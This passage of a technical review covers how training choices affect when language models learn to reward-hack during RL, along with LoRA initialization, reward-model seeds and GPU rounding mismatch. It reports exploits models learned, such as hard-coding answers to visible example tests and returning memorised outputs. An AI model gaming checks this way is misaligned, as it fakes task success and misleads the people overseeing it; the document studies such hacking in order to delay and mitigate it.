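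The other 20 runs had a different loophole. The model was prompted to write the most minimalist code that would pass the example tests shown in the prompt, and the loophole check ran only those examples. A program that returned the examples' answers earned full reward. Deng and colleagues counted an answer as an exploit only if it passed every example and failed all the other tests, so a decent but buggy solution did not qualify.

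They used these data to build SimHack, a simulator that predicts onset without running the training. It tracks the model's behaviour, not its weights. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, an exploit, or anything else. The starting values come from sampling the untrained model. Each simulated step then goes as follows.

1. The simulator takes the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step.
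2. For each prompt, it draws the outcomes of the rollouts at random from the three probabilities (a multinomial draw). A prompt with a 1% exploit probability yields no exploit in 16 rollouts 85% of the time.
3. It turns the rewards into advantages within each prompt's group, as GRPO does.
4. It calculates how the reinforced behaviours affect every prompt, including prompts outside the batch. Each combination of prompt and behaviour has learned numbers that describe how strongly it influences others and how strongly others influence it.
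5. It updates the probabilities and moves on to the next step.

The update works on log-odds, the logarithm of a behaviour's probability divided by the probability of "anything else". If Δ is the total change in a behaviour's log-odds since the start of training, then

new Δ = Δ + η(A × Δ + b)

Here, A strengthens or weakens the change so far, b adds a new change, and η follows the recipe's learning rate. Both A and b depend on the outcomes the simulator just drew. The full version also smooths the updates over time, much as AdamW does.

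Because b can be positive for prompts outside the batch, an exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on hundreds of others. Prompt order affects the simulation because the exploit has more time to spread if a problem with a strong influence on others comes early.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same random prompt order, by finding the parameters that made the observed outcomes most likely. They then simulated 100 runs of the larger model with each of eight recipes. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three real runs of the larger model, which take about 49 GPU-hours each.

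### How well the simulator predicts onset

SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of a recipe were used to predict five others. SimHack also ranked the eight recipes more accurately. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with real onset, compared with 0.67 for predictions from five real runs.

| Recipe for the larger model | Error of five real runs | Error of SimHack |
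|---|---|---|
| Random order 1 | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| Random order 2 | 27.9% | 13.8% |
| Exploit-prone problems first | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Exploit-prone problems last | 44.5% | 18.1% |
| Easy problems first | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 40.3% | 19.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |

A simulator can predict better than real runs here because the median of 100 simulated runs is much less noisy than the median of five real ones. Even a perfect forecast would have an expected error of about 16.6%, which is 1/√2 of the error of five real runs, because the five test runs are noisy too. SimHack's error was even lower, probably partly by luck, so eight recipes are too few to show the simulator's true error.

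The errors of the real runs also roughly show how much onset varies within a recipe. If onsets follow a normal distribution, the medians of two groups of five differ by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. This implies a standard deviation of about 15% of the typical onset for the easy-first recipe, about 74% for the recipe with exploit-prone problems last, and about 45% on average over the seven recipes with any spread. These estimates come from only ten runs per recipe, and runs that never reach the halfway mark distort them.

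All ten runs of a recipe use the same prompt order, so none of that spread comes from the shuffle. GPU arithmetic and the starting values of the LoRA weights could contribute to it, in addition to the rollouts and the environment.

### What a good fit can show about causes

Within a recipe, the simulator's only source of randomness is the sampling of rollout outcomes. If simulated onsets varied as widely as real ones, rollout sampling would be enough to produce the spread. Deng and colleagues show similar distributions of simulated and real onsets for some representative recipes, but their scores cover only the median and the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset.

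The simulator is less impressive at predicting the 20th percentile than the median. Its average loss was 7.9%, against 8.3% for five real runs, and it did worse than the real runs on three of the seven recipes with any error. Because the loss penalises a late prediction four times as heavily as an early one, a loss of 7.9% could mean a prediction 10% too late or 39% too early.

Even a perfect match would not rule out other sources of randomness. SimHack doesn't model rounding errors, but when rounding changes a sampled token, the effect on the counts of outcomes is indistinguishable from ordinary sampling luck. It also doesn't model the starting values of new weights, which could change how strongly one prompt influences another. SimHack uses the same influences in every simulated run. Its parameters come from real runs in which all these sources were active, so they may already include some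 of their effects.

The simulator is also less reliable for very rare exploits. If no sample from the untrained model contains an exploit for a given prompt, the simulator uses a small positive probability instead of zero, and the choice of that number could affect how soon exploits appear for that prompt.

### Curricula that delay exploiting

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to look for safer orders of the same problems. They designed curricula by hand, picked the four that did best in simulation, and trained real models on them. For comparison, they used a random order and three simple curricula: exploit-prone problems first, exploit-prone problems last, and easy problems first. The four chosen curricula took 96.6% more steps on average to reach onset. Across all eight orders, simulated and real onset had a rank correlation of 0.79.

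The chosen curricula also produced 4.7% more answers, in relative terms, that were both correct and exploit-free before onset. Part of that gain may come from the later onset, which gives the model more time to learn exploit-free solutions.

The easy-first curriculum reached onset earlier than many of the others. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because it leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few honest successes compete with an exploit. Consistent with this, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that every run on a hard set of problems learned to exploit, compared with only 60% of runs on an easier set.

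The simulator can also point to individual problems that spread exploits. Deng and colleagues ranked prompts by how much an exploit on one of them raises the chance of exploits on the others. The top three were all from the loophole with visible example tests:

- For a problem about colouring a grid, the model returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else.
- For a problem about the minimum number of steps, it returned the input number itself, except for an input of 1.
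- For a problem about joining strings, it just reversed each string and put them together in reverse order.

In this environment, ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at the start and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. The ranking comes from the fitted model, though, and the real runs test only the curricula. A direct test would be to remove these three problems, or move them to the end, and train again.

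### Why curricula don't settle the effect of a shuffle

A curriculum can produce orders that a random shuffle almost never would. Suppose 100 of the 992 problems are prone to the exploit. The first ten steps use 160 problems, and a curriculum can include all 100 exploit-prone problems among them, or none. A random shuffle includes 16 on average, and between 9 and 23 in about 95% of cases. If an extreme order doubles the time to onset, it therefore doesn't follow that two random shuffles will differ by nearly as much.

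The argument is weaker if only a few problems matter. If three problems are decisive, about a quarter of random shuffles put all three in the same half of the pass, which is as lopsided as a deliberate curriculum. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), which involves no language model, tried ten random orders of the six segments of a game level. Average win rates ranged from 64.5% to 95.2%, though the lowest average included one training run that failed completely.

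Curricula can also have little effect on accuracy. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, used GRPO to train small models on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems, and compared random sampling with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed orders. They found no consistent difference in accuracy. On arithmetic problems with eleven or more steps, for example, Llama-3.2-1B solved 27% after random sampling and 28% after an easy-to-hard curriculum.

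That result covers only the end of training, and Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that order may still affect how fast a model learns. An average can also hide changes in what the model learns. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that an easy-to-hard order favoured hard problems and a hard-to-easy order favoured easy ones, but neither did as well overall as a uniform mixture. Order could similarly affect an exploit that the model learns on only some problems.

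### Experiments that change only the shuffle

Dong and Qin isolated the effect of order most cleanly. They used the starting model to sample answers to grade-school math problems once, then trained pairs of runs on the same answers. In 16 of these pairs, the two runs differed only in the order of the minibatches. The differences in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 points for a single run. GPU arithmetic probably contributed little, because repeating an identical update gave exactly the same result in all 17 checks.

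Seven points is a lot, but this training is unusual. The model never samples new answers, so it cannot discover an exploit missing from the original pool. Dong and Qin's main training runs also used only eight rollouts per update, compared with 256 in most of Deng and colleagues' runs. Smaller batches make each update depend more on which rollouts it contains.

Studies in which the model keeps sampling new rollouts report much smaller differences, but they usually change something else along with the order. *LEAD* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, varied a seed for the data order, though rollout sampling probably varied too. In *DAGent* (2026), which trains research agents, the seed also sets the starting values of the LoRA weights. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to find items on a computer screen, the seed also controls rollout sampling and the selection of 8,000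 training prompts. Yu and colleagues varied the task order and rollout sampling together. All four studies used three seeds.

| Study | What the seed changes | Spread in final scores |
|---|---|---|
| *LEAD*, GRPO runs | order, probably rollout sampling | standard deviation 1.25 points |
| Yu and colleagues, reward for outcome only | order, rollout sampling | standard deviation 1.0 point |
| *DAGent*, its own agents | order, starting values of LoRA weights | standard deviation below 1.6 points |
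| *WinDOM*, best model | choice of prompts, order, rollout sampling | range of 0.4 to 0.9 points |

If the sources act independently, the shuffle's contribution can't be much larger than these totals, although three seeds give only a rough estimate. These figures all measure success at the task, and other behaviour can vary more. In the three GRPO runs in *LEAD*, accuracy ranged only from 46.5% to 48.9%, while average answer length ranged from 1,847 to 2,282 tokens, a difference of 24%.

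There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of how the shuffle affects exploits, but Deng and colleagues have data that could provide one. Two of their eight test recipes, with ten runs each, differ only in the random order of the problems, and they treat the two orders as separate prediction targets. Given the spread within each recipe, the median onsets would have to differ by roughly 40% for a difference to be reliably detectable with ten runs per order. Two orders are also too few to estimate how much results vary across shuffles in general.

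A researcher could get a first estimate from the fitted simulator by simulating a thousand random orders, with many runs of each, and comparing the variation between orders with the variation within them. The estimate's accuracy would depend on how well SimHack has learned the influence of each problem on the others. The simulations need only an ordinary processor, while a single real run of the larger model takes about 49 GPU-hours.

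## Newly added weights

Whether a run adds weights that start at random depends on how developers train and score the model.

| Setup | New weights that start at random | What they can affect |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one of the two small matrices in each added pair | how each update changes the model |
| PPO | usually the output layer ("value head") of the model that predicts the reward | advantages, especially early ones |
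| Learned reward model | usually the output layer that produces the score | which answers earn reward |
| Full fine-tuning with GRPO and a fixed checker | none | nothing |

In simulated robot control, by contrast, the whole network usually starts with random weights, unless researchers give pairs of runs the same initial weights.

### The first step of a LoRA run

LoRA's pair of small matrices, A and B, turns a frozen weight matrix W₀ into

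W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ takes d inputs, then A is an r × d matrix and B has r columns. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64, and α is a constant that sets the scale. By default, B starts at zero and A at random values. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) found that this works better on average than the reverse.

Since B starts at zero, BA is zero, and the starting model is exactly the pretrained model whatever the seed. The model is therefore equally likely to use a given exploit at the start of every run. The random values in A begin to matter only with the first update.

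Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, so that a plain gradient step in full fine-tuning would change W by −ηG, where η is the learning rate. The chain rule gives the gradients of the two small matrices:

gradient for B = (α/r)GAᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r)BᵀG = 0

The first step leaves A alone and moves B to −η(α/r)GAᵀ. Putting this B back into the formula for W gives

change in W = −η(α/r)² GAᵀA

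Apart from the scale, this is the full gradient multiplied by the random matrix AᵀA, which keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in the directions of A's rows. Suppose a weight matrix has one row and two inputs, its gradient is (3, 4), and r is 1. With A = (1, 0) the step follows (3, 0), and with A = (0, 1) it follows (0, 4). Both steps reduce the loss, but they change different weights.

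A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains, on average, r/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. For r = 32 and d = 2,560, the width of Qwen3-4B, that is 1.25% of the squared gradient norm. Even with identical rollouts, the first steps of two seeds would be nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.012.

*LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) describes the LoRA update as the full gradient plus random noise. He and Fan (2026) calculate the size of that noise for normally distributed values in *LoRA-GA²*. With suitable scaling, the average over many draws of A is exactly the full gradient. However, the expected squared error of a single draw is (d + 1)/r times the gradient's squared norm, or about 80 times in this example.

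### Why the effect on behaviour may be small

Two very different changes to the weights can have similar effects on what the model writes. For a single token, the gradient is the product of an error signal and the layer's input x. After the first step of full fine-tuning, the layer's output for another input y changes in proportion to the dot product x·y. With LoRA, it changes in proportion to (Ax)·(Ay), where A is LoRA's randomly initialized matrix. These effects are similar because random projections roughly preserve dot products.

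At rank 32, an update on input x changes the output for x by an amount that varies between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 25% (√(2/32)) in one matrix. Qwen3-4B has 252 matrices that commonly receive adapters. If they contributed equally and independently, the variation would average out to about 1.6%. When x and y are unrelated (x·y = 0), the random draw of A still makes the update on x change the output for y, by about 18% of the effect on x in one matrix but only about 1% over all 252. The draw of A could therefore alter how far a rewarded exploit on one problem spreads to others. These random effects would be larger with adapters on only a few matrices or with a very low rank.

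The AI company Thinking Machines similarly argues in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that LoRA should learn much like full fine-tuning if it covers the layers that hold most of the weights. In its reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics, LoRA reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning even at rank 1. With Qwen3-8B, training progressed almost identically at different ranks. Each rank needs its own random A, so the random draw can't have affected reward much, though runs with equal reward could still have learned different exploits.

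### Adam and later steps

The formula above assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW builds, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. Its first step moves every entry of B by about the learning rate, however large or small that entry's gradient is:

change in W ≈ −η(α/r) sign(GAᵀ)A

The update still lies in the subspace spanned by A's rows, but it is no longer the full gradient multiplied by AᵀA, because small and large entries of GAᵀ now contribute equally.

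From the second step on, B is no longer zero, so A also receives a gradient and the subspace starts to change. For plain gradient descent, He and Fan prove that the formula with a fixed A remains a good approximation while the learning rate times the number of steps is small. For Adam, Thinking Machines points out that each entry of A moves by about the learning rate per step. The number of steps needed to transform A is therefore the size of its starting values divided by the learning rate. With 2,560 inputs, the entries start at up to about 0.02. Even if every step goes in the same direction, A needs around 200 steps to change substantially at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and around 2,000 at 10⁻⁵, which is more than many reinforcement learning runs take.

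Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* that the starting subspace can still affect the update after training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 500 steps with DAPO, a relative of GRPO. They tried a random A and also starting values computed from the pretrained weights, aligned with either the strongest or the weakest directions of each matrix. With PiSSA and MiLoRA, two earlier methods of this second kind, the trained updates were still concentrated in the directions where they had started.

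| Start | Random A? | Directions | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | yes | random | 62.4% | 2.96 points |
| LoRA-RLPO | no | strongest | 65.0% | 0.55 |
| LoRA-RLMO | no | weakest | 63.8% | 1.64 |
| MiLoRA | no | weakest | 51.7% | 0.98 |
| PiSSA | no | strongest | 4.6% | 3.26 |

PiSSA's collapse is weak evidence about random draws, because deliberately chosen starting weights can line up with a matrix's strongest directions, which a random A would almost never do. PiSSA also starts with a nonzero B and much larger values. LoRA-RLPO uses the same directions without either of these, and it trained well.

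The last column is more relevant here. Except for PiSSA, the methods that start without a random A varied less between runs than standard LoRA, as expected if the random draw of A contributed to the variation. However, standard deviations from a few runs are imprecise, and the starting values may also have made training steadier in other ways.

### The value head in PPO

PPO's value model is often a copy of a language model with a new output layer that predicts the reward. In the simplest version, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the prediction. If the new layer's weights start at random values, the first predictions are arbitrary. Suppose a rollout earns 1 if it contains a working exploit and 0 otherwise, and the average reward is 0.1.

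| Predicted reward | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (accurate) | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the update also reinforces failures. An error that is the same for every rollout of a prompt cancels out on average, because it raises or lowers the probability of whatever the model happens to sample. But it still adds noise, so a single batch can move the model in the wrong direction.

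PPO usually also compares the predictions before and after each token. A token that happens to raise a random prediction then gets a positive advantage even if it doesn't increase the reward. This kind of error depends on what the model wrote, so it doesn't cancel. It could make a rare exploit more or less likely before the run has sampled it.

A warm-up reduces the problem. The trainer first updates only the value model, using rollouts from the unchanged language model, and starts updating the language model once the value model's predictions are reasonable. Some differences between seeds will remain because the value model has seen only a limited number of rollouts. Starting the output layer at zero removes the random draw, although the early predictions are still wrong. No published experiment seems to have varied only the value head's starting values and counted exploits.

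### The output head of a reward model

When no program can check an answer, developers often train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a new one that gives a single score. A different seed can produce a reward model with different flaws. The reward model's seed affects how likely an exploit is to earn reward, so it can change which exploits exist as well as whether a run finds them. The seeds of LoRA weights and value heads instead affect how likely the model being trained is to produce an exploit.

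This variation only enters if each run trains its own reward model. If all runs share one, its flaws are part of the recipe.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully and writing factual summaries. On held-out data like the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

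The reward models disagreed much more when their scores selected the text. On the first two tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. On the Reddit task, reinforcement learning against one reward model further reduced the agreement among them. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, so the fine-tuning seed was the smaller source of disagreement. Developers usually start from a single pretrained model, which leaves only the fine-tuning seed to vary.

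Averaging several reward models helps when their flaws differ. With the largest models, the summaries of Reddit posts that a single reward model chose beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% when averaging five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% when averaging five with different pretraining seeds.

Averaging reward models does not remove flaws that they share. In one example, with the averaged reward and with three of the five individual reward models, about half of the answers were in list format after reinforcement learning for helpfulness, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. The exploit was common enough among the models to survive averaging. Its strength still seems to have depended on the reward model, though chance in the reinforcement learning could also explain the differences between models.

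Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward heads on a frozen Gemma-2B model with the same data and settings, so any variation came from the heads alone. They gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Part of that variation may be harmless. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, comparisons between answers to one prompt don't determine the overall level of the scores. GRPO also removes any constant added to every score for a prompt when it subtracts the group mean. Only disagreement about which answer is better, or by how much, creates different exploits.

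Banerjee and colleagues propose penalising the model more for drifting towards answers whose reward estimates are uncertain. In their experiments, this made the resulting rewards less variable. This penalty would not stop an exploit that every head confidently scores highly.

### Separating starting weights from data order

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on four classification tasks to separate the effect of a new output layer, or head, from that of data order. The head had 2,048 weights, or 0.0006% of the model. The researchers gave the head and the data order separate seeds and ran every combination, 25 by 25 on each of three small tasks and 15 by 15 on a larger one, for a total of 2,100 runs.

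| Task | Standard deviation, all runs | Same head, different orders | Same order, different heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 6.1 points | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Entailment | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Grammar | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Sentiment (larger) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two sources contribute about equally. The table also shows that fixing either one leaves most of the spread. Fixing the head removes only about 10% of the variance on the paraphrase task and 20% on the grammar task. Most of the rest must come from particular combinations of head and order (a head that does well with one order can fail with another), or from randomness that neither seed controls.

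They also report that the best and worst seeds differ significantly on every task, but comparing only the extremes exaggerates the significance. The best and worst of 25 averages would typically differ with a p-value of about 0.008 even if seeds had no effect. The evidence is still strong that the head matters on the paraphrase and entailment tasks (p-values of 0.000002 and 0.0003) and that data order matters on the sentiment task (0.00001). The head may matter less on the sentiment task because that task is larger, which gives the model more updates to move away from its starting values.

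Many newer studies can't separate the effect of A from that of the shuffle. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model on supervised examples to reason in Greek. It trained one recipe with three seeds, each of which set both A and the shuffle. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. That range was larger than any effect of data or recipe the study had measured. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

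The low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. An unlucky A, an unlucky order, or the combination of the two could have caused this. The runs differed little in other behaviour. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words.

The learning rate can determine how much the seed matters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained classifiers for unsafe prompts with 15 seeds, each of which set both the starting values and the batch order. When the learning rates were fixed in advance, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs on one model scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning. With tuned rates, every LoRA run came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning's median.

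A seed can also control less than its users expect. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) trained models on images and text, and its code used the seed for the starting weights and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) but not for shuffling the data. All three runs in each group therefore saw the same batches in the same order, so the spread in their results doesn't include the effect of data order.

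## GPU arithmetic and the gap between generating and training software

Rounding on GPUs adds random noise that changes the rollouts a training run produces, which makes runs differ from one another. It also makes the generating and training software compute different probabilities for the same rollout, even though both use the same weights. This difference, called *training-inference mismatch*, can make a run's performance collapse.

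### Why the order of addition matters

Most language models train in BF16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Most kernels add in the more precise 32-bit format FP32 and round only the result to BF16. This makes the errors smaller, but the order of addition can still change the result. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a short program adds four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The total should always be zero, but even with 64-bit numbers the program gets 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

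### Random kernels and batch-dependent kernels

Some kernels can give different results when they repeat the same calculation. If a hundred GPU cores each add a number to one shared total, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first, and that order can change the total. This operation, an *atomic add*, is usually absent from the forward pass, which computes a language model's token probabilities. However, a common attention kernel, FlashAttention, uses it in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. A widely used version of that kernel avoids atomic adds but needs 40% more arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) also names atomic adds as a common reason why training doesn't repeat exactly. Two runs with identical rollouts can therefore have slightly different weights after an update.

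Other kernels give identical results when rerun on the same input but are not batch-invariant, meaning that the result for one row can change with the number of rows processed together. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times and got identical results. But multiplying only the first row of one matrix gave a different answer from multiplying the whole matrix and reading off the first row. When a kernel has few rows to process, it often splits each sum among several cores to keep the GPU busy, which changes the order of the additions.

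A server batches whatever requests have arrived, so its load affects the rounding in every response. During reinforcement learning, the batch also shrinks as short rollouts finish, so a change in one rollout's length can change the arithmetic for all the others still in progress on the same server.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of load by giving Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 grade-school math problems at three different loads. They used SGLang, a text-generation program similar to vLLM, and the model always chose the most likely token, so sampling could not cause differences. The model's text changed with the load on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

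### From a rounding error to a different rollout

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times, again always taking the most likely token. The model produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight as "New York City". Presumably the two continuations were almost equally likely, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to change which one ranked first. With batch-invariant kernels, all thousand responses were identical.

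When tokens are sampled with a fixed seed, a rounding difference rarely changes any given token, but the chance that it changes at least one grows with the length of the rollout. Suppose the model has two possible next tokens, and the first has a probability of 60.00% in one run and 60.01% in another. The software draws the same random number between 0 and 1 in both runs and selects the first token if the number is below that token's probability. The runs therefore differ only if the number falls between 0.6000 and 0.6001, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, two rollouts have about a 10% chance of differing somewhere in 1,000 tokens and a 63% chance in 10,000. After the first different token, the model continues from different text, so the remaining tokens usually differ too.

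Long rollouts almost always differ in practice. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to competition mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, using fixed seeds, up to 8,192 tokens per answer, and twelve combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. Each problem produced an average of 12.00 different texts, so no two combinations ever gave the same text for a problem.

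A rollout that changes in this way is another draw from nearly the same probabilities. If rounding moves an exploit's propensity from 0.1% to 0.1001%, runs will discover the exploit about as often as before, but they may be different runs. The noise adds little variation when two runs have different sampling seeds, because their rollouts would differ anyway. When every seed is the same, the noise may be the only reason one run samples the exploit and the other doesn't.

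### When the generator and the trainer disagree

The generating software generates one token at a time, while the training software processes whole rollouts at once. The two programs use different kernels and round in different places. When Xin and colleagues recomputed rollouts with an ordinary trainer, only 1.0% to 47.7% of the token probabilities matched the original values exactly.

Most differences are tiny, but some are not. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote about a mathematics problem. After "The problem states", the generating software produced "that", the token to which it gave the highest probability. The training software, using the same weights, gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

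Let μ be the probabilities from the generating software and π those from the training software. A basic policy-gradient method assumes that the rollouts come from π:

intended update = average of (advantage × gradient of log π), over rollouts from π

actual update = average of (advantage × gradient of log π), over rollouts from μ

Weighting each rollout by its importance ratio, π/μ, corrects the error on average. But for a long rollout, this ratio is the product of thousands of token ratios, so it can become very large or very small. Most methods therefore limit the ratio or discard extreme cases, which brings back some of the error.

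This mismatch needs no randomness at all. Two programs can each repeat their own results perfectly and still disagree with each other every time.

Thinking Machines tested the effect with three mathematics runs. Without correction, reward collapsed partway through the run, with a spike in the loss around step 318. The run with importance weighting stayed stable, and so did the run in which the generator and trainer gave exactly the same probabilities.

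There are two reasons to doubt that result. Rounding errors are tiny and seem equally likely to be positive or negative, so they should mostly cancel in an update that averages over thousands of tokens. And with only one run per condition, the collapse could have been chance.

Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, a generator whose probabilities exactly match the trainer's, and compared it with vLLM. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, the training reward stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps when the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, and to about 0.4 when the trainer used vLLM's own. VeXact was also more stable with two further seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

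Rounding errors also don't cancel out completely, because the generator samples a token more often when rounding has raised that token's probability. On average, the sampled tokens are therefore less likely under the trainer than under the generator. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, measured this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The average difference in log-probability was 0.00065 per token, but the responses averaged about 5,600 tokens, so the total was 3.65. That makes a typical response about 38 (e^3.65) times less likely under the trainer. For Qwen3-8B-Base, whose responses averaged about 1,070 tokens, the factor was 1.5.

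Zhong and colleagues found a second bias when the trainer recomputed the old probabilities. The mismatch shifted the loss more for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones. Such a bias can build up over many steps. When the trainer used vLLM's probabilities, 17.3% of token probabilities in the first ten steps moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The zero is surprising because updates for other tokens would normally push at least a few the wrong way.

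VeXact uses batch-invariant kernels, so it removes the random noise as well as the mismatch. Comparing it with vLLM therefore can't show which of the two causes the collapse.

### Compiled and eager software

Ke and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate them. Software can run a model in *eager* mode, which carries out each operation separately and rounds the intermediate results to BF16. In *compiled* mode, it merges several operations into one kernel, which can keep the intermediate results in FP32 until the end. Ke and colleagues tried all four combinations of these modes in the generator (vLLM) and the trainer (Hugging Face's software), using the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

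| | Compiled trainer | Eager trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled generator | stable | collapsed |
| Eager generator | collapsed | stable |

Training was stable when both programs compiled and when neither did. By default, vLLM compiles and the Hugging Face trainer does not, which is one of the combinations in which training collapsed.

The stable combinations still used vLLM's ordinary kernels, so the load on the server could change their results. Random noise was therefore not enough to cause a collapse. However, Ke and colleagues report no repeats with other seeds. If two of the four runs had collapsed by chance, the probability that they would be the two crossed combinations is one in six.

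The follow-up experiments make chance much less likely. Ke and colleagues looked for the places where compiling changes the rounding and found three:

- the calculation that encodes each token's position for attention (RoPE)
- an activation function in the feed-forward layers (SwiGLU)
- a normalisation step, together with the addition just before it (residual RMSNorm)

They then changed the eager trainer to keep intermediate results in FP32 at these places, as compiled vLLM does, and tested four models from the Qwen family with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All four collapsed with the default settings. None collapsed with the fix at all three places, with the fix for RoPE alone, or with a fully matched generator and trainer. If exactly one of each model's four runs had collapsed at random, the probability that it was always the default run would be 1 in 256. A second dataset gave the same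 pattern for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The RoPE fix adds 0.9% to 2.0% to the time for the forward and backward passes, compared with 5.3% to 10.9% for all three fixes. It leaves most of the mismatch in place. At fixed weights, it reduced the average difference in log-probability by 22% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 9% in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 3% in Qwen3-1.7B. The average size of the mismatch is therefore a poor predictor of whether a run will collapse. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors distort the updates more in some places than in others.

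One possible reason is that rounding errors in these places don't average out to zero. If values fall evenly between the numbers that BF16 can represent, rounding up and rounding down should balance. Ke and colleagues found that matrix multiplication outputs are spread almost evenly between these numbers, while the values at the three places are not. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the values were most uneven before the normalisation step, whereas RoPE accounted for most of the reduction in mismatch.

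### Rare tokens and mixture-of-experts models

Mismatch has a larger effect on the importance ratio for unlikely tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express a token's ratio as

ratio = p + (1 − p) × e^ε

Here, p is the token's probability under the trainer, and ε is the difference between the trainer's log-odds for the token and the generator's. They found that the typical size of ε hardly depends on how likely the token is. But the same ε has very different effects:

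| Token's probability under the trainer | Ratio if ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.72 |
| 50% | 1.86 |
| 99% | 1.02 |

This could matter for a rare exploit, which may begin with an unlikely token. A common correction caps the ratio at a fixed value, such as 2. In this example, the cap reduces the weight of the 0.1% token by about a quarter and leaves the other two unchanged. It could therefore make a rare exploit, or a rare correct solution, slightly slower to learn. Yu, Zhao and colleagues propose a cap that tightens as tokens become more likely, so that it treats errors of the same size alike. In their tests on mathematics, this cap gave the highest average accuracy on all three models, but they did not look at exploits.

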